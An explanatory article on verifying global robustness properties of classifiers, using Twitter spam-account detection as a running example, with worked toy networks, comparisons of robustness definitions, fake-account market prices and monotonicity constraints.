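# Global robustness properties for neural networks and their use in spam-account detection and other security tasks

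## What is a global robustness property, and why would a spam filter need one?

A global robustness property is a requirement on a classifier's outputs that must hold for every possible input, or for every pair of inputs. Most researchers in robust machine learning check only that small changes to particular examples, usually images, do not change their classification. The stronger requirement is attractive in computer security because spammers and fraudsters choose the classifier's inputs. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts and proved that it satisfies five such properties. Their detector is an ensemble of logic rules, while much of the later work concerns neural networks, and a proof for one kind of model does not carry over to the other.

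### A spam account and its score

A detector of this kind works on a list of numbers, called features, that describe an account. Chen and colleagues used 15, including the account's age in days, its number of followers and the share of its tweets that contain links. Such features can help distinguish bots from humans. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) found that the bots in a set of 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts were 1,429 days old on average, compared with 2,420 days for the human accounts. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the bots had about 175 followers and the humans about 9,800. Nearly half of the human accounts were verified, so the gap on the whole platform was probably smaller.

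A very simple detector might start every account at a score of −2.0, add 1.2 if the account is younger than 90 days, add 0.5 if it has fewer than 200 followers, and add 0.9 if more than half of its tweets contain links. An account that is 40 days old, has 120 followers and puts links in 70% of its tweets would score 0.6. The detector of Chen and colleagues adds up evidence in the same way, with many more rules, and labels an account malicious when the score reaches a threshold of zero. To evade the simple detector with the same threshold, the spammer posts harmless tweets until only 45% of the account's tweets contain links. The last rule stops applying, the score drops to −0.3, and the detector labels the account benign although it still sends the same spam.

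Two rates describe how well a detector works on accounts with known labels. The true positive rate is the share of malicious accounts that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of benign accounts that it wrongly flags. An ordinary tree-based detector that Chen and colleagues trained for comparison had a true positive rate of 87.0% and a false positive rate of 2.3% on 4,000 test accounts. At that false positive rate, a platform with a million genuine users would wrongly flag 23,000 of them. Neither rate measures how well the detector works once spammers start padding their timelines.

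A neural network computes its score differently. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function, most often the ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative values into zero. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, give an example small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLU neurons:

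output = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

To turn the network into a toy spam detector, let x₁ be the share of tweets with links and x₂ be how new the account is, and subtract 1 from the output so that the threshold is zero. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, the score is the larger of 2x₁ − 1 and x₁ + x₂ − 1. An account at (0.8, 0.4) scores 0.6, so the detector labels it "malicious".

### Local robustness

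A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, for a chosen distance ε, if

for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

Here x is one given input and x′ ranges over all its neighbours. The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often the largest change in any single feature. With ε set to 0.1 in the toy network, every neighbour of the account at (0.8, 0.4) has a first input of at least 0.7. The score therefore stays at or above 0.4 and the label cannot change, so the network is locally robust at that account. It is not locally robust at (0.55, 0.4), which scores 0.1, because the neighbour at (0.45, 0.3) scores −0.1.

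To describe a whole classifier, researchers repeat this check at many test points and report the share that pass. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset as the number of certified inputs divided by the total number of inputs. For the two toy accounts, this would be 50%.

The share also depends on the verifier, the program that tries to prove the property, because it may fail to certify an input that is in fact robust. For one network that classifies images of handwritten digits, Maleki and Adibi certified 14% of the inputs with a fast verifier, 22% with a slower one and 36% with the two combined, against an upper limit of 48%. Chance in training affects the share too. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on digit images that differed only in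 their random starting point. All ten were about 99.4% accurate, but the share of 100 test images at which a network was provably robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. Ten networks are a small sample, but the spread is so wide that test accuracy is clearly a poor guide to robustness.

### From one input to all inputs

A global property applies to all inputs rather than to particular test points. Chen and colleagues write it as either "for all x, φ(x)" or "for all x and x′, φ(x, x′)", where φ is usually a requirement on the outputs that applies when the inputs meet some condition. An example with one input is "every account less than a day old that puts a link in every tweet gets a score of at least zero". An example with two is "if two accounts agree in everything but their followers, the one with more followers does not get the higher score". The second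 example belongs to a family of properties that Chen and colleagues designed around what a spammer can change cheaply.

Neural network researchers often use a version based on distance. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as (ε, δ)-globally robust if, for all x and x′ in the input region that differ by at most ε in every feature, the outputs differ by at most δ. The toy network satisfies this with δ = 2ε. When each input changes by at most ε, both 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ change by at most 2ε, so the larger of the two does too. This argument covers every pair of accounts, including accounts that nobody has created yet.

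The property requires similar scores for close inputs rather than the same label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that no non-trivial classifier can give both inputs in every close pair the same label, because some inputs always lie next to the boundary between two labels.

In program verification, a safety property is one that a single bad run of the program can refute. A run of a neural network is one pass from input to output, and the input determines it completely, so "for all runs" means the same as "for all inputs". Local robustness is a safety property because x and its label are known in advance, so one neighbour with a different label refutes the claim. The requirement about followers is different because no single account can violate it. An account with 120 followers and a score of 0.6 is acceptable on its own,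 and so is an account with 500 followers and a score of 0.9, but if they are otherwise identical, the two together violate the requirement. A property that takes two runs of the same system to refute is called a two-safety property, and its counterexample is a pair of inputs.

The idea predates its use for neural networks. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) noted that some security policies, such as secure information flow, cannot be stated as requirements on individual runs, and introduced the wider class of hyperproperties to express them. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) counts robustness among the requirements that call for comparing several runs.

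The second free input makes verification harder. A verifier must analyze two copies of the network, and it can no longer search only a small region in which many ReLU neurons stay on one side of zero. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the verifier Reluplex could check local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for those with a few dozen. Methods have improved since, and the 2026 tool of Athavale and colleagues handles networks with hundreds of neurons, while local verifiers now handle thousands.

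### Drift and deliberate evasion

A high percentage on the test set is only an estimate, and it applies to inputs after deployment only if they resemble the test set. Chen and colleagues argue that in security, inputs often do not.

One cause is drift, a change in the data between training and use. *Trident* (2026) describes how malware changes as defenders patch software and update their detectors, and attackers modify their programs in response. A classifier that isn't retrained gradually gets worse. Retraining usually requires experts to label fresh samples, which is slow and expensive. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), detectors built on account features also lost accuracy as bot makers learned to imitate people, and researchers have mostly reacted to new types of bot after they appeared.

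In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 13 older collections of accounts and tested them on two later ones. They used macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to bots and humans. Four standard classifiers that relied on profile data scored between 48 and 68 on a collection from 2020, but between 23 and 36 on a 2023 collection of bots driven by language models. Their own method, designed for such shifts, reached 87 on the 2023 bots from profile data alone. The profiles therefore still held useful information, and the standard classifiers had probably learned patterns that no longer applied.

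These figures measure accuracy, and robustness may not decay in the same way. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust image classifiers on several kinds of images and found that their robustness, including their certified robustness, carried over to a kind they had not seen. Le and Cao got mixed results from a milder test, which compared images from the same dataset. They split their 100 test images in half and compared each network's certified share on one half with its share on the other. The correlation was always above 0.96 for handwritten digits, but fell as low as 0.31 for photographs of the surface of Mars.

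Drift alone is thus only a moderate reason to want global properties. Attackers are a much stronger reason, because a spammer deliberately searches for inputs that defeat the classifier, while nobody chose those images for that purpose. Suppose a detector is locally robust at 95% of test accounts. The spammer needs only one workable account profile outside the robust region and can then register it a thousand times. The 95% average is of little use here because the spammer doesn't have to choose profiles from the test accounts. Malware authors already search in this way, and *Trident* cites evidence that they often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools.

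Katyal simulated such an attacker on a classifier that judges accounts by their text. The classifier looked serviceable on unmodified test accounts, with an AUC (the chance that a random bot gets a higher score than a random human) of 0.842. Rewriting the bots' tweets to match human habits in links, hashtags and capital letters lowered the AUC to 0.785. Moving the feature values directly toward those of humans lowered it to 0.466, which is worse than chance. This second attack is an upper bound on what rewriting could achieve, and the dataset is small.

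Testing more points would not close the gap. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen observe that a finite set of neighbourhoods cannot practically cover a high-dimensional input space, and that robustness in the neighbourhoods checked does not imply robustness elsewhere. Even if each of the 15 Twitter features could only be "low" or "high", there would be 32,768 combinations, eight times the number of test accounts Chen and colleagues had. The neighbourhoods are also too small to include large changes, such as when a spammer stops posting links and that feature drops from 0.7 to 0.

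A property that holds for all inputs still holds even if spammers change their habits or hunt for weak spots in the classifier. Retraining produces a different classifier, which needs a new proof.

### Consistency and correctness

Such a proof establishes that the outputs are consistent with one another, but they can still be wrong. For example, a detector that labels every account benign is perfectly robust, because no change to an account alters its label. It even meets the requirement that all close pairs get identical labels, which no useful classifier can meet. Yet it catches no spam, even though it is 99% accurate if one account in a hundred is malicious.

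*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes two standards of robustness. The "constant in the ball" standard requires a classifier to give every neighbour of an input x the correct label for x, while the "exact in the ball" standard requires it to give each neighbour that neighbour's own correct label. A detector that labels every account correctly can fail the constant standard, because two similar accounts may belong to different classes. If the neighbourhood covers the whole input space, the best classifier under the constant standard gives every input the same label, while the best under the exact standard is the true labelling.

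On a test set, where the labels are known, researchers can avoid the problem by counting only points that are both robust and correctly classified. A global property cannot include correctness in this way, because nobody has the correct label for every possible account. It has to rest on what the defender believes about spam, for instance that more followers should never make an account more suspicious. If that belief is mistaken, a detector proven to satisfy the property applies the mistake to every input. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the properties as constraints and look for the detector that satisfies them with the smallest error on labelled accounts.

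## Why can ordinary robustness not hold everywhere, and what is asked instead?

A classifier that uses two labels cannot keep its label under every small change if a series of small changes can lead from any input to any other. Suppose the classifier labels input a benign and input b malicious. We can draw a path from a to b inside the input space and mark points p₀ = a, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ = b along it, each at most ε from the next. The label is benign at p₀ and malicious at pₙ, so it must change between some pᵢ and pᵢ₊₁, which are at most ε apart.

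In the toy spam network, with ε = 0.1, one such path runs through (0, 0), (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2) and so on to (1, 1). The label changes between (0.4, 0.4), which scores −0.2, and (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0. A smaller ε only means the path needs more steps. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier computes its label, so it applies to rule and tree ensembles as well as to neural networks. It also works for discrete features. For example, a follower count changes in steps of one, which is small enough if ε is at least one. The argument fails only if the input space has gaps wider than ε.

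*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if a classifier is locally robust at distance ε at two inputs with different labels, those inputs are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need both labels. Every classifier that is robust on both sides of its boundary therefore has a strip in between of inputs where it is not robust at that distance.

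Researchers have repaired the definition in several ways. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed meaning of "global robustness", so a claim that a network is globally robust is hard to interpret without the exact formula.

### A detector with one feature

Athavale and colleagues (2026) compare two of the repaired definitions on a network with one real-valued input x. Read as a spam detector, the network gives each input the score F(x) = x and labels it malicious when x is zero or more. An input may change by up to 1.5. Ordinary robustness fails for inputs between −1.5 and 1.5. For example, an account at 1.1 can move to −0.4 and be labeled benign.

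Several of the definitions need a measure of confidence. One is the margin, the gap between the score of the chosen class and that of its closest rival. The example has two class scores, x for "malicious" and 0 for "benign", so the margin is |x|. The other measure is a probability. Neural networks usually compute it with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each class score and divides by the sum over all classes. For two classes this gives

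confidence(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−|x|)),

which is 50% at the boundary, 75% at a margin of 1.1 and 95% at a margin of 3.

### Bounding the change in the scores

A label jumps at the boundary, so no classifier with more than one label has a finite Lipschitz constant, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Its scores can still change gradually, so the (ε, δ) definition limits those instead. With several class scores it reads:

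for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |F_c(x) − F_c(x′)| ≤ δ for every class c.

Besides allowing for inputs on the boundary, the definition saves engineers from choosing a suitable distance for each test point, according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. These distances would have to differ because a point deep inside a class should tolerate much larger changes than one near the edge. Engineers still have to choose ε and δ, and the result depends on their choice. In a local version of the test on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, three of five inputs passed with an allowed score change of 0.01, four with 0.02 and all five with 0.03.

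F(x) = x satisfies the definition with δ = 1.5, but the account at 1.1 can still become benign at −0.4, because its score moves by exactly 1.5. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object to the definition because users of a classifier care about its labels, which a bound on the scores does not directly cover.

An experiment by Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) shows how large the difference can be. They trained small image classifiers in several ways and used a verifier to check neighbourhoods of test images. One network, trained to limit its Lipschitz constant, kept its output change within the bound for 100% of the clothing images but kept the correct label throughout the neighbourhood for only 34%. On traffic signs, the figures were 97% and 4.5%. Part of the gap comes from images that the network already misclassified.

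A bound on the scores does protect the label if the margin is large enough. Suppose that each class score changes by at most δ and that the winning class leads every other class by at least m. In the worst case the winner loses δ and a rival gains δ, which leaves a lead of

m − δ − δ = m − 2δ.

If m is greater than 2δ, the lead is still positive and the label stays the same. An (ε, δ) guarantee applies to every input, so it also guarantees that the label stays the same for every input with a margin above 2δ.

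The rule can require a larger margin than necessary. With class scores of x and 0, it requires a margin above 3, but a margin above 1.5 is enough because only one score changes. Splitting the score evenly into x/2 and −x/2 gives the same labels and probabilities. Each score then changes by at most 0.75, so the rule requires a margin above 1.5.

The converse is false. For example, a detector's score could equal x up to 2 and then climb a thousand times as steeply. Inputs with a margin above 1.5 would still keep their label when x changes by up to 1.5, but a change of 1.5 can move the score by 1,500.

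Limiting the Lipschitz constant is a stronger requirement than bounding the output change. If the constant is L, an input change of ε moves the output by at most Lε. Casadio and colleagues state this for neighbourhoods of a single input, and the same reasoning covers all pairs. They also note that the converse fails, because an output can jump by a small amount over an arbitrarily short distance. Rule-based detectors often jump this way. The three-rule detector's score drops by 0.9 as soon as the share of tweets with links falls to 50%, so the detector has no finite Lipschitz constant. But its three rules add up to 2.6, so no change to an account can move the score by more than that.

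### Refusing to answer near the boundary

Leino and colleagues keep the requirement on labels but let the classifier decline to give one. They add an extra output, written ⊥, and require that

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x′), or F(x) = ⊥, or F(x′) = ⊥.

The example detector can meet this by rejecting all inputs from −0.75 to 0.75. A strip 1.5 wide then separates the benign region from the malicious one, and no single allowed step can cross it.

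The same method works for other classifiers. It rejects every input at which the original classifier is not locally robust at distance ε/2. If two accepted inputs are within ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so it has the same label as each of them, and the two inputs therefore share a label. In operation, the system runs a local robustness check on every incoming account and returns a label only if the account passes. Leino and colleagues build the check into the network itself by comparing the margin with a bound on how fast the scores can change.

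A platform still has to decide what to do with the rejected accounts. If it lets them through, a spammer at x = 1 only has to move to 0.5 to get in. If it blocks them, it also blocks honest accounts, such as one at −0.5. Human review avoids both problems, but it costs money, and a spammer can flood the reviewers with borderline accounts. How useful the definition is for a spam filter therefore depends on how well the platform handles the rejected accounts.

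### Confidence in one answer or in both

In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues use the network's own confidence to decide which inputs to exempt. They took the idea from Chen and colleagues' work on rule-based detectors and applied it to neural networks. For a confidence threshold τ, they require that

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and confidence(x) > τ ⇒ class(x) = class(x′).

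The property is asymmetric because the condition on confidence applies only to x. The neighbour x′ must have the same label whatever its confidence. The property therefore requires local robustness at every input that the network classifies with high confidence.

For the example detector, the lowest threshold that works follows from the distance to the boundary. An input with a margin above 1.5 cannot cross it, while inputs with smaller margins can. The threshold must therefore be the confidence at a margin of 1.5:

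1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82.

In 2026 Athavale and colleagues argued that this is often too strict. They describe a network that is 95% sure that an image shows a dog and, after a change of a few pixels, 60% sure that it shows a cat. The asymmetric property counts this as a failure at a threshold of 80%, even if the operator would never act on a 60% answer. Their symmetric version applies the condition to both inputs:

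for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, confidence(x) > τ and confidence(x′) > τ ⇒ class(x) = class(x′).

A violation now needs one confident malicious input and one confident benign input within 1.5 of each other. If both have margins above 0.75, they are more than 1.5 apart, so the threshold falls to

1 / (1 + e^(−0.75)) ≈ 0.68.

At a confidence threshold of 75% (a margin of 1.1), the example detector satisfies the symmetric property and violates the asymmetric one. The account whose margin moves from 1.1 to −0.4 starts with a confidence just above 75% and ends with about 60%.

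Any network that satisfies the asymmetric property at some threshold also satisfies the symmetric one at that threshold and all higher thresholds. The example shows that the converse is false. If the classifier rejects every input whose confidence is at most τ, the symmetric property is the same as Leino and colleagues' requirement.

The weaker, symmetric property is sometimes easier to prove. On a network that recognizes human activities from 561 sensor readings, Athavale and colleagues allowed each reading to change by 1/200 of its range. At a threshold of 90%, they proved the symmetric property, but their tool ran out of time on the asymmetric one, which remains undecided. At 60%, they found a counterexample to the symmetric property. It also refutes the asymmetric property, although the tool ran out of memory when checking that one directly.

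For spam detection, the choice between the symmetric and asymmetric properties depends on what the platform does with low-confidence labels. Evasion succeeds when the detector labels a malicious account benign and the platform accepts the label. If the platform accepts a benign label at 60% confidence, the symmetric property permits this evasion. The symmetric property makes sense only if the platform sends such accounts to review, as Athavale and colleagues assume. Without review, a defender needs the asymmetric property.

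### The smallest margin that is enough

The definitions so far take a threshold and ask whether the classifier passes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead look for the lowest threshold at which it does. They measure confidence by the margin and treat each class separately. A classifier is globally robust for a class at margin m if

for all x and every allowed change from x to x′: margin(x) ≥ m ⇒ class(x′) = class(x),

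where x ranges over inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. The smallest such m is the minimal globally robust bound. For the example detector it is 1.5, which is the asymmetric property's threshold of 82% expressed as a margin.

Treating the classes separately suits a spam filter, whose operator worries much more about changes that get a malicious account classified as benign than about the reverse. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also define a targeted version for classifiers with many classes. An engineer might tolerate changes that get a dog classified as a cat but not as a truck. Besides small adjustments to every feature, their definition covers changes such as brightening an image or blacking out part of it.

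Athavale and colleagues also searched for a minimum confidence, but measured it as a probability. For a small network that predicts credit risk, trained on 1,000 records and 71% accurate, they found that global robustness holds above a confidence of 75%, to the nearest five percentage points. With two classes, every probability corresponds to one margin, and 75% corresponds to a margin of about 1.1. With more classes, the same margin can give different confidences. A margin of 2 gives a confidence of 88% with one rival class, but only 45% with nine equally strong ones. Anyone reporting a "minimum confidence" should therefore say whether it is a probability or a margin.

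The minimal bound is a worst case over the whole input space, so a single region where the classifier's output changes steeply can raise it for every account, even if few accounts fall in that region.

### Dividing the input space

Another way to avoid the impossibility argument is to create gaps that the path cannot cross. The fairness verifiers CertiFair and Fairify divide the inputs by their categorical features, those with separate values such as "employed" and "unemployed", and compare inputs only within the same part. Athavale and colleagues describe this as treating inputs in different parts as too far apart to count as neighbours.

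Suppose the example detector also has a feature for whether the account is verified. Verified and unverified accounts then form two parts, and x still varies continuously within each. The impossibility argument applies inside each part, so the detector must give all accounts in the same part the same label. F(x) = x therefore fails the requirement, but a detector that flags every unverified account and no verified one meets it. Athavale and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, since a useful classifier should be able to change its answer when only continuous features change. The guarantee also does not cover failures in which an account's label changes to benign because it obtains verification.

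Fairness can be easier to satisfy than robustness. A typical fairness property requires the same label for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender. A network that ignores gender satisfies it exactly. If the other features may also differ slightly, the path argument applies again, because we can alternate the gender at each step while slowly changing everything else. The argument applies only when the permitted changes, made one after another, can reach the whole input space. A useful classifier can therefore satisfy a property that keeps some features fixed, even if the property allows very large changes to the others.

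The definitions place quite different demands on the example detector:

| Definition, with an allowed change of 1.5 | What F(x) = x needs to pass | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for every close pair | Cannot pass | Nothing |
| Bounded output change | δ of at least 1.5 | Labels of inputs with small margins |
| Rejection | Reject inputs from −0.75 to 0.75 | Rejected inputs |
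| Asymmetric confidence | Threshold of about 82% | Inputs from −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Symmetric confidence | Threshold of about 68% | Pairs in which either input lies from −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Minimal globally robust bound | Margin of 1.5 | Inputs with smaller margins |
| Partition by categories | Cannot pass | Pairs in different categories |

### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying all class scores by the same positive number changes the confidence but not the label. Doubling the example detector's score from x to 2x raises the threshold for the asymmetric property from 82% to 95%, and for the symmetric one from 68% to 82%. Halving the original score to x/2 lowers the thresholds to 68% and 59%. A vendor whose contract requires asymmetric robustness at 70% could therefore meet that requirement by halving the scores, without making evasion any harder. The (ε, δ) definition is just as easy to game, because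 dividing the scores by 1,000 reduces a δ of 1.5 to 0.0015.

The guarantee still holds after rescaling and protects the same inputs. In all three versions of the detector, asymmetric robustness covers the inputs with x below −1.5 or above 1.5. The threshold alone is misleading, so a comparison between two detectors should report which inputs, or what share of known malicious accounts, lie above it.

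Another remedy is to divide the margin by the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues explain that the result is a distance within which the label cannot change. For a two-class detector with a single score it is

certified distance = |F(x)| / L.

Doubling the scores doubles both |F(x)| and L, so the certified distance does not change. In the example, L is 1 and the certified distance is |x|, which is the exact distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues stress that a large margin does not indicate robustness unless L is known and small. An ordinary network can have a much larger margin than a Lipschitz-bounded one, yet a far smaller change to the input can reduce that margin to zero.

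The exact constant is usually unknown, and a quick estimate that multiplies the layers' constants tends to be much too high. A certified distance based on that estimate is still valid but may be too short to be useful. For rule ensembles, which have no finite L, one can divide the margin by δ instead, since rescaling affects both equally.

### Guarantees that cover nothing

If no input reaches the confidence threshold, a confidence-based property holds automatically. Suppose x in the example ranges only from −1 to 1. The confidence then never exceeds 73%, so the detector passes both tests at the 82% threshold, although a change of 1.5 can still switch the classification of many accounts from malicious to benign. A classifier that rejects every input satisfies the definition of Leino and colleagues in the same way.

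They reply that nobody trains for robustness alone. They judge a network by its verified-robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it both classifies correctly and certifies as robust, so a network that rejects everything scores zero. In 2021 they reached 63% on handwritten digits for changes of up to 1.58 in Euclidean distance. This result shows that the network does not reject everything, but because it comes from a finite test set, it does not measure how much of the whole input space the network accepts.

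Athavale and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that low-confidence networks can be safe in this empty sense, but replied that an accurate network with low confidence is badly calibrated, and that other research already addresses calibration. A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration also limits the rescaling trick, since doubling the scores of a well-calibrated network makes it overconfident. But calibration describes averages over ordinary data, so a network can be well calibrated on a test set and still be badly wrong on inputs a spammer designed.

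Calibration can show that a guarantee covers very few inputs. One of their networks, trained on records of criminal defendants to predict reoffending, was 74% accurate. They could prove that ethnicity did not affect its answers, but only when its confidence was above 99.9%, and they found a counterexample at 96.9%. A well-calibrated network with that accuracy would rarely be 99.9% confident, so the proof would apply to few defendants. If the network were often that confident, it would be overconfident.

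A direct way to check that the guarantee is not empty is to look for a witness, an input that exceeds the threshold. The 2026 tool of Athavale and colleagues does not search specifically for one, but it tests the centres of the regions it analyses. These tests found witnesses for every network they studied except the one for aircraft collision avoidance, so the guarantee for that network might be empty.

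A single witness, meaning one confident input, is weak evidence that a guarantee is useful. For the symmetric property, it may not even show that the guarantee is more than trivial. Suppose a detector is often very sure that an account is malicious but never more than 60% sure that one is benign. At a threshold of 80%, all its confident inputs are labeled malicious, so no two of them can have different labels. The symmetric property then holds no matter how easily spammers can obtain a benign label. A defender should look for confident inputs in both classes and, preferably, also report how many malicious accounts the threshold covers.

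### Inputs that never occur

"All inputs" includes many that make no sense. Most combinations of 561 sensor readings do not correspond to any human movement, and an account with no tweets cannot have links in 70% of them. A single counterexample among such inputs refutes a global property, even if the classifier behaves well on every input it will ever receive.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that their property could be restricted to meaningful inputs if anyone could define them formally, but that such a definition generally does not exist. A proof for all inputs also covers the meaningful ones, though the resulting bound may be higher than necessary. Their argument is strongest for images. Account features are easier to constrain, because a defender can write down ranges and rules such as "an account with no tweets has no links". Fukuda and colleagues include such ranges in their definition,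 which covers only inputs whose features each lie between a lower and an upper limit. These limits still allow impossible combinations of individually possible values.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes measuring the probability that an input drawn from a chosen distribution violates robustness, instead of requiring robustness everywhere. Nonsensical inputs then hardly matter, because they have little or no probability. This measure is sensible for random faults but much weaker against spammers, who search for the rare inputs that fail. Casadio and colleagues found that random perturbations of images almost never exposed a violation, but a verifier could prove robustness around at most 1.5% of images when the network was accurate and had no special training.

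One can also check only the inputs that arrive. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) monitors a classifier at run time and raises an alarm when close inputs receive very different outputs. A classifier with the global property never triggers an alarm, but the absence of alarms does not establish the property, because inputs that nobody has submitted yet may violate it. A monitor avoids the problem of meaningless inputs, but it can detect an evasion only after the spammer has submitted the account.

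## Which properties describe what a spammer can change cheaply?

Distance is a sensible way to measure an attack on an image classifier, because every pixel has the same scale and a person won't notice if each one changes slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is why most robustness research relies on distance, and they argue that security classifiers often need other properties.

A spammer has no reason to keep changes small. Suppose an account has posted 100 tweets, 70 of them with links. A simple program can post 600 harmless tweets, which lowers the share with links from 70% to 10%. This change spans a large part of the feature's range but costs almost nothing. Shortening the user name from five characters to four changes its length by only one, but accounts with such short names are expensive.

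The features also have different units, so a distance of 1 can mean one follower, one day of age, or the difference between no links and a link in every tweet. If ε is 1, the spammer can put links in any share of tweets but can make the account only one day older. Rescaling the features helps with the units, but a cheap change can still be a large one. Chen and colleagues therefore start from what a change costs the attacker.

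### Low-cost features

They call a feature low-cost if an attacker can set it to almost any value without much time, effort or money. Eight of the 15 features in their spam-account detector are low-cost, and they form four groups of two:

- the length of the user name, as long as it has at least five characters, and the length of the profile description
- the total number of tweets over seven months and the average number per day
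- the share of tweets with links and the share with unique links
- the share of tweets that mention another user with "@" and the share with unique mentions

The other seven features count as high-cost. They are the account's age, the number of accounts it follows, its number of followers, the ratio of accounts followed to followers, two measures of how the number of accounts it follows varies from day to day, and how similar its tweets are to one another.

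"High-cost" only means that a feature is not on the low-cost list. Some of these features are easy to change in at least one direction. For instance, a spammer can lower both the number of accounts followed and the ratio by unfollowing people.

### What fake accounts cost

To find out how user names and followers affect prices, Chen and colleagues collected 6,125 posts from an underground forum that offered Twitter accounts for sale. Accounts with names of four characters or fewer cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those with longer names. Prices also rose with the number of followers, which sellers advertised in tiers from 500 to 250,000.

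Most sellers didn't mention the length of the name, and their accounts averaged $148. The sellers who did mention it may not be typical, and a simple average can't separate the effect of a short name from that of other selling points, such as many followers. A short name probably raises the price by itself, since sellers gave short names a special tag, but the fivefold gap is only a rough guide to how much.

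Newer measurements suggest that the order of costs still holds. The cheapest option is a new account with no followers. To register one, a spammer usually needs a code from a text message, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell such codes. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks their prices. A code for X, formerly Twitter, cost $0.10 on average, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025). According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index covers only the price and stock of these codes, so it has no data on followers, age or name length. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, found that ready-made fake accounts on X cost only about one euro cent.

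Accounts that already have followers cost more than new ones. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues collected 38,253 listings for accounts on five platforms in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024). The median asking price for an X account was $17, and the X listings that gave a follower count had a median of 3,077 followers. At these prices, a spammer would pay about $17,000 for a thousand accounts with followers, but $100 for the codes to register a thousand new ones. The $17 figure doesn't show that prices have fallen since the forum prices were recorded, because it is a median and the forum prices are averages from a different market.

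A spammer can also buy followers for an existing account. Sellers offer them in cheap packages of 100 or so, but the followers may not last. Five weeks after a test purchase of likes, followers and other engagement, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that X had removed 82% of the fake accounts that delivered it. The audience that comes with an established account may last longer. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) studied YouTube channels listed on Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts, and found that channels given a new identity kept gaining subscribers and that YouTube did not suspend most of them.

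Newer evidence on short names comes from X, which announced a marketplace for unused names in October 2025. Engadget's *X's handle marketplace will sell some 'rare' usernames for millions of dollars* (2025) reports that rare names could cost from $2,500 to more than seven figures, and that length is one factor in the price. According to X, many ordinary names, such as a first name and a surname, come with a subscription. Length is only a rough guide to value, since X's examples of rare names include both the three-letter @fly and the seven-letter @compute.

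New accounts are still the cheapest, accounts with followers cost more, and short names can cost far more than either. Followers are the most doubtful item on the high-cost list, because $17 is not much for a single account and artificial followers are cheap. A defender who moved followers to the low-cost list would have to retrain the detector and prove the new properties.

### Monotonicity

A detector F is monotonically increasing in a feature j if

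for all x, x′: xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i ≠ j ⇒ F(x) ≤ F(x′).

In other words, raising the feature while all others stay the same never lowers the score. If the detector is monotonically decreasing in a feature, raising it never increases the score. Chen and colleagues require a direction for six features:

| Feature | When it goes up, the score must not | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts followed | Fall | Spammers follow many people in the hope that some will follow back |
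| Share of tweets with links | Fall | Posting many links is suspicious |
| Share of tweets with unique links | Fall | Posting many links is suspicious |
| Length of user name | Fall | Short names are expensive |
| Age in days | Rise | Spammers open new accounts to get around blocklists |
| Followers | Rise | Followers are expensive |

One sentence in their paper counts only two increasing features, but its explanations and tables give four.

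The three-rule detector from earlier satisfies the directions for links, age and followers, because its rules only add to the score when an account has many links, is new or has few followers.

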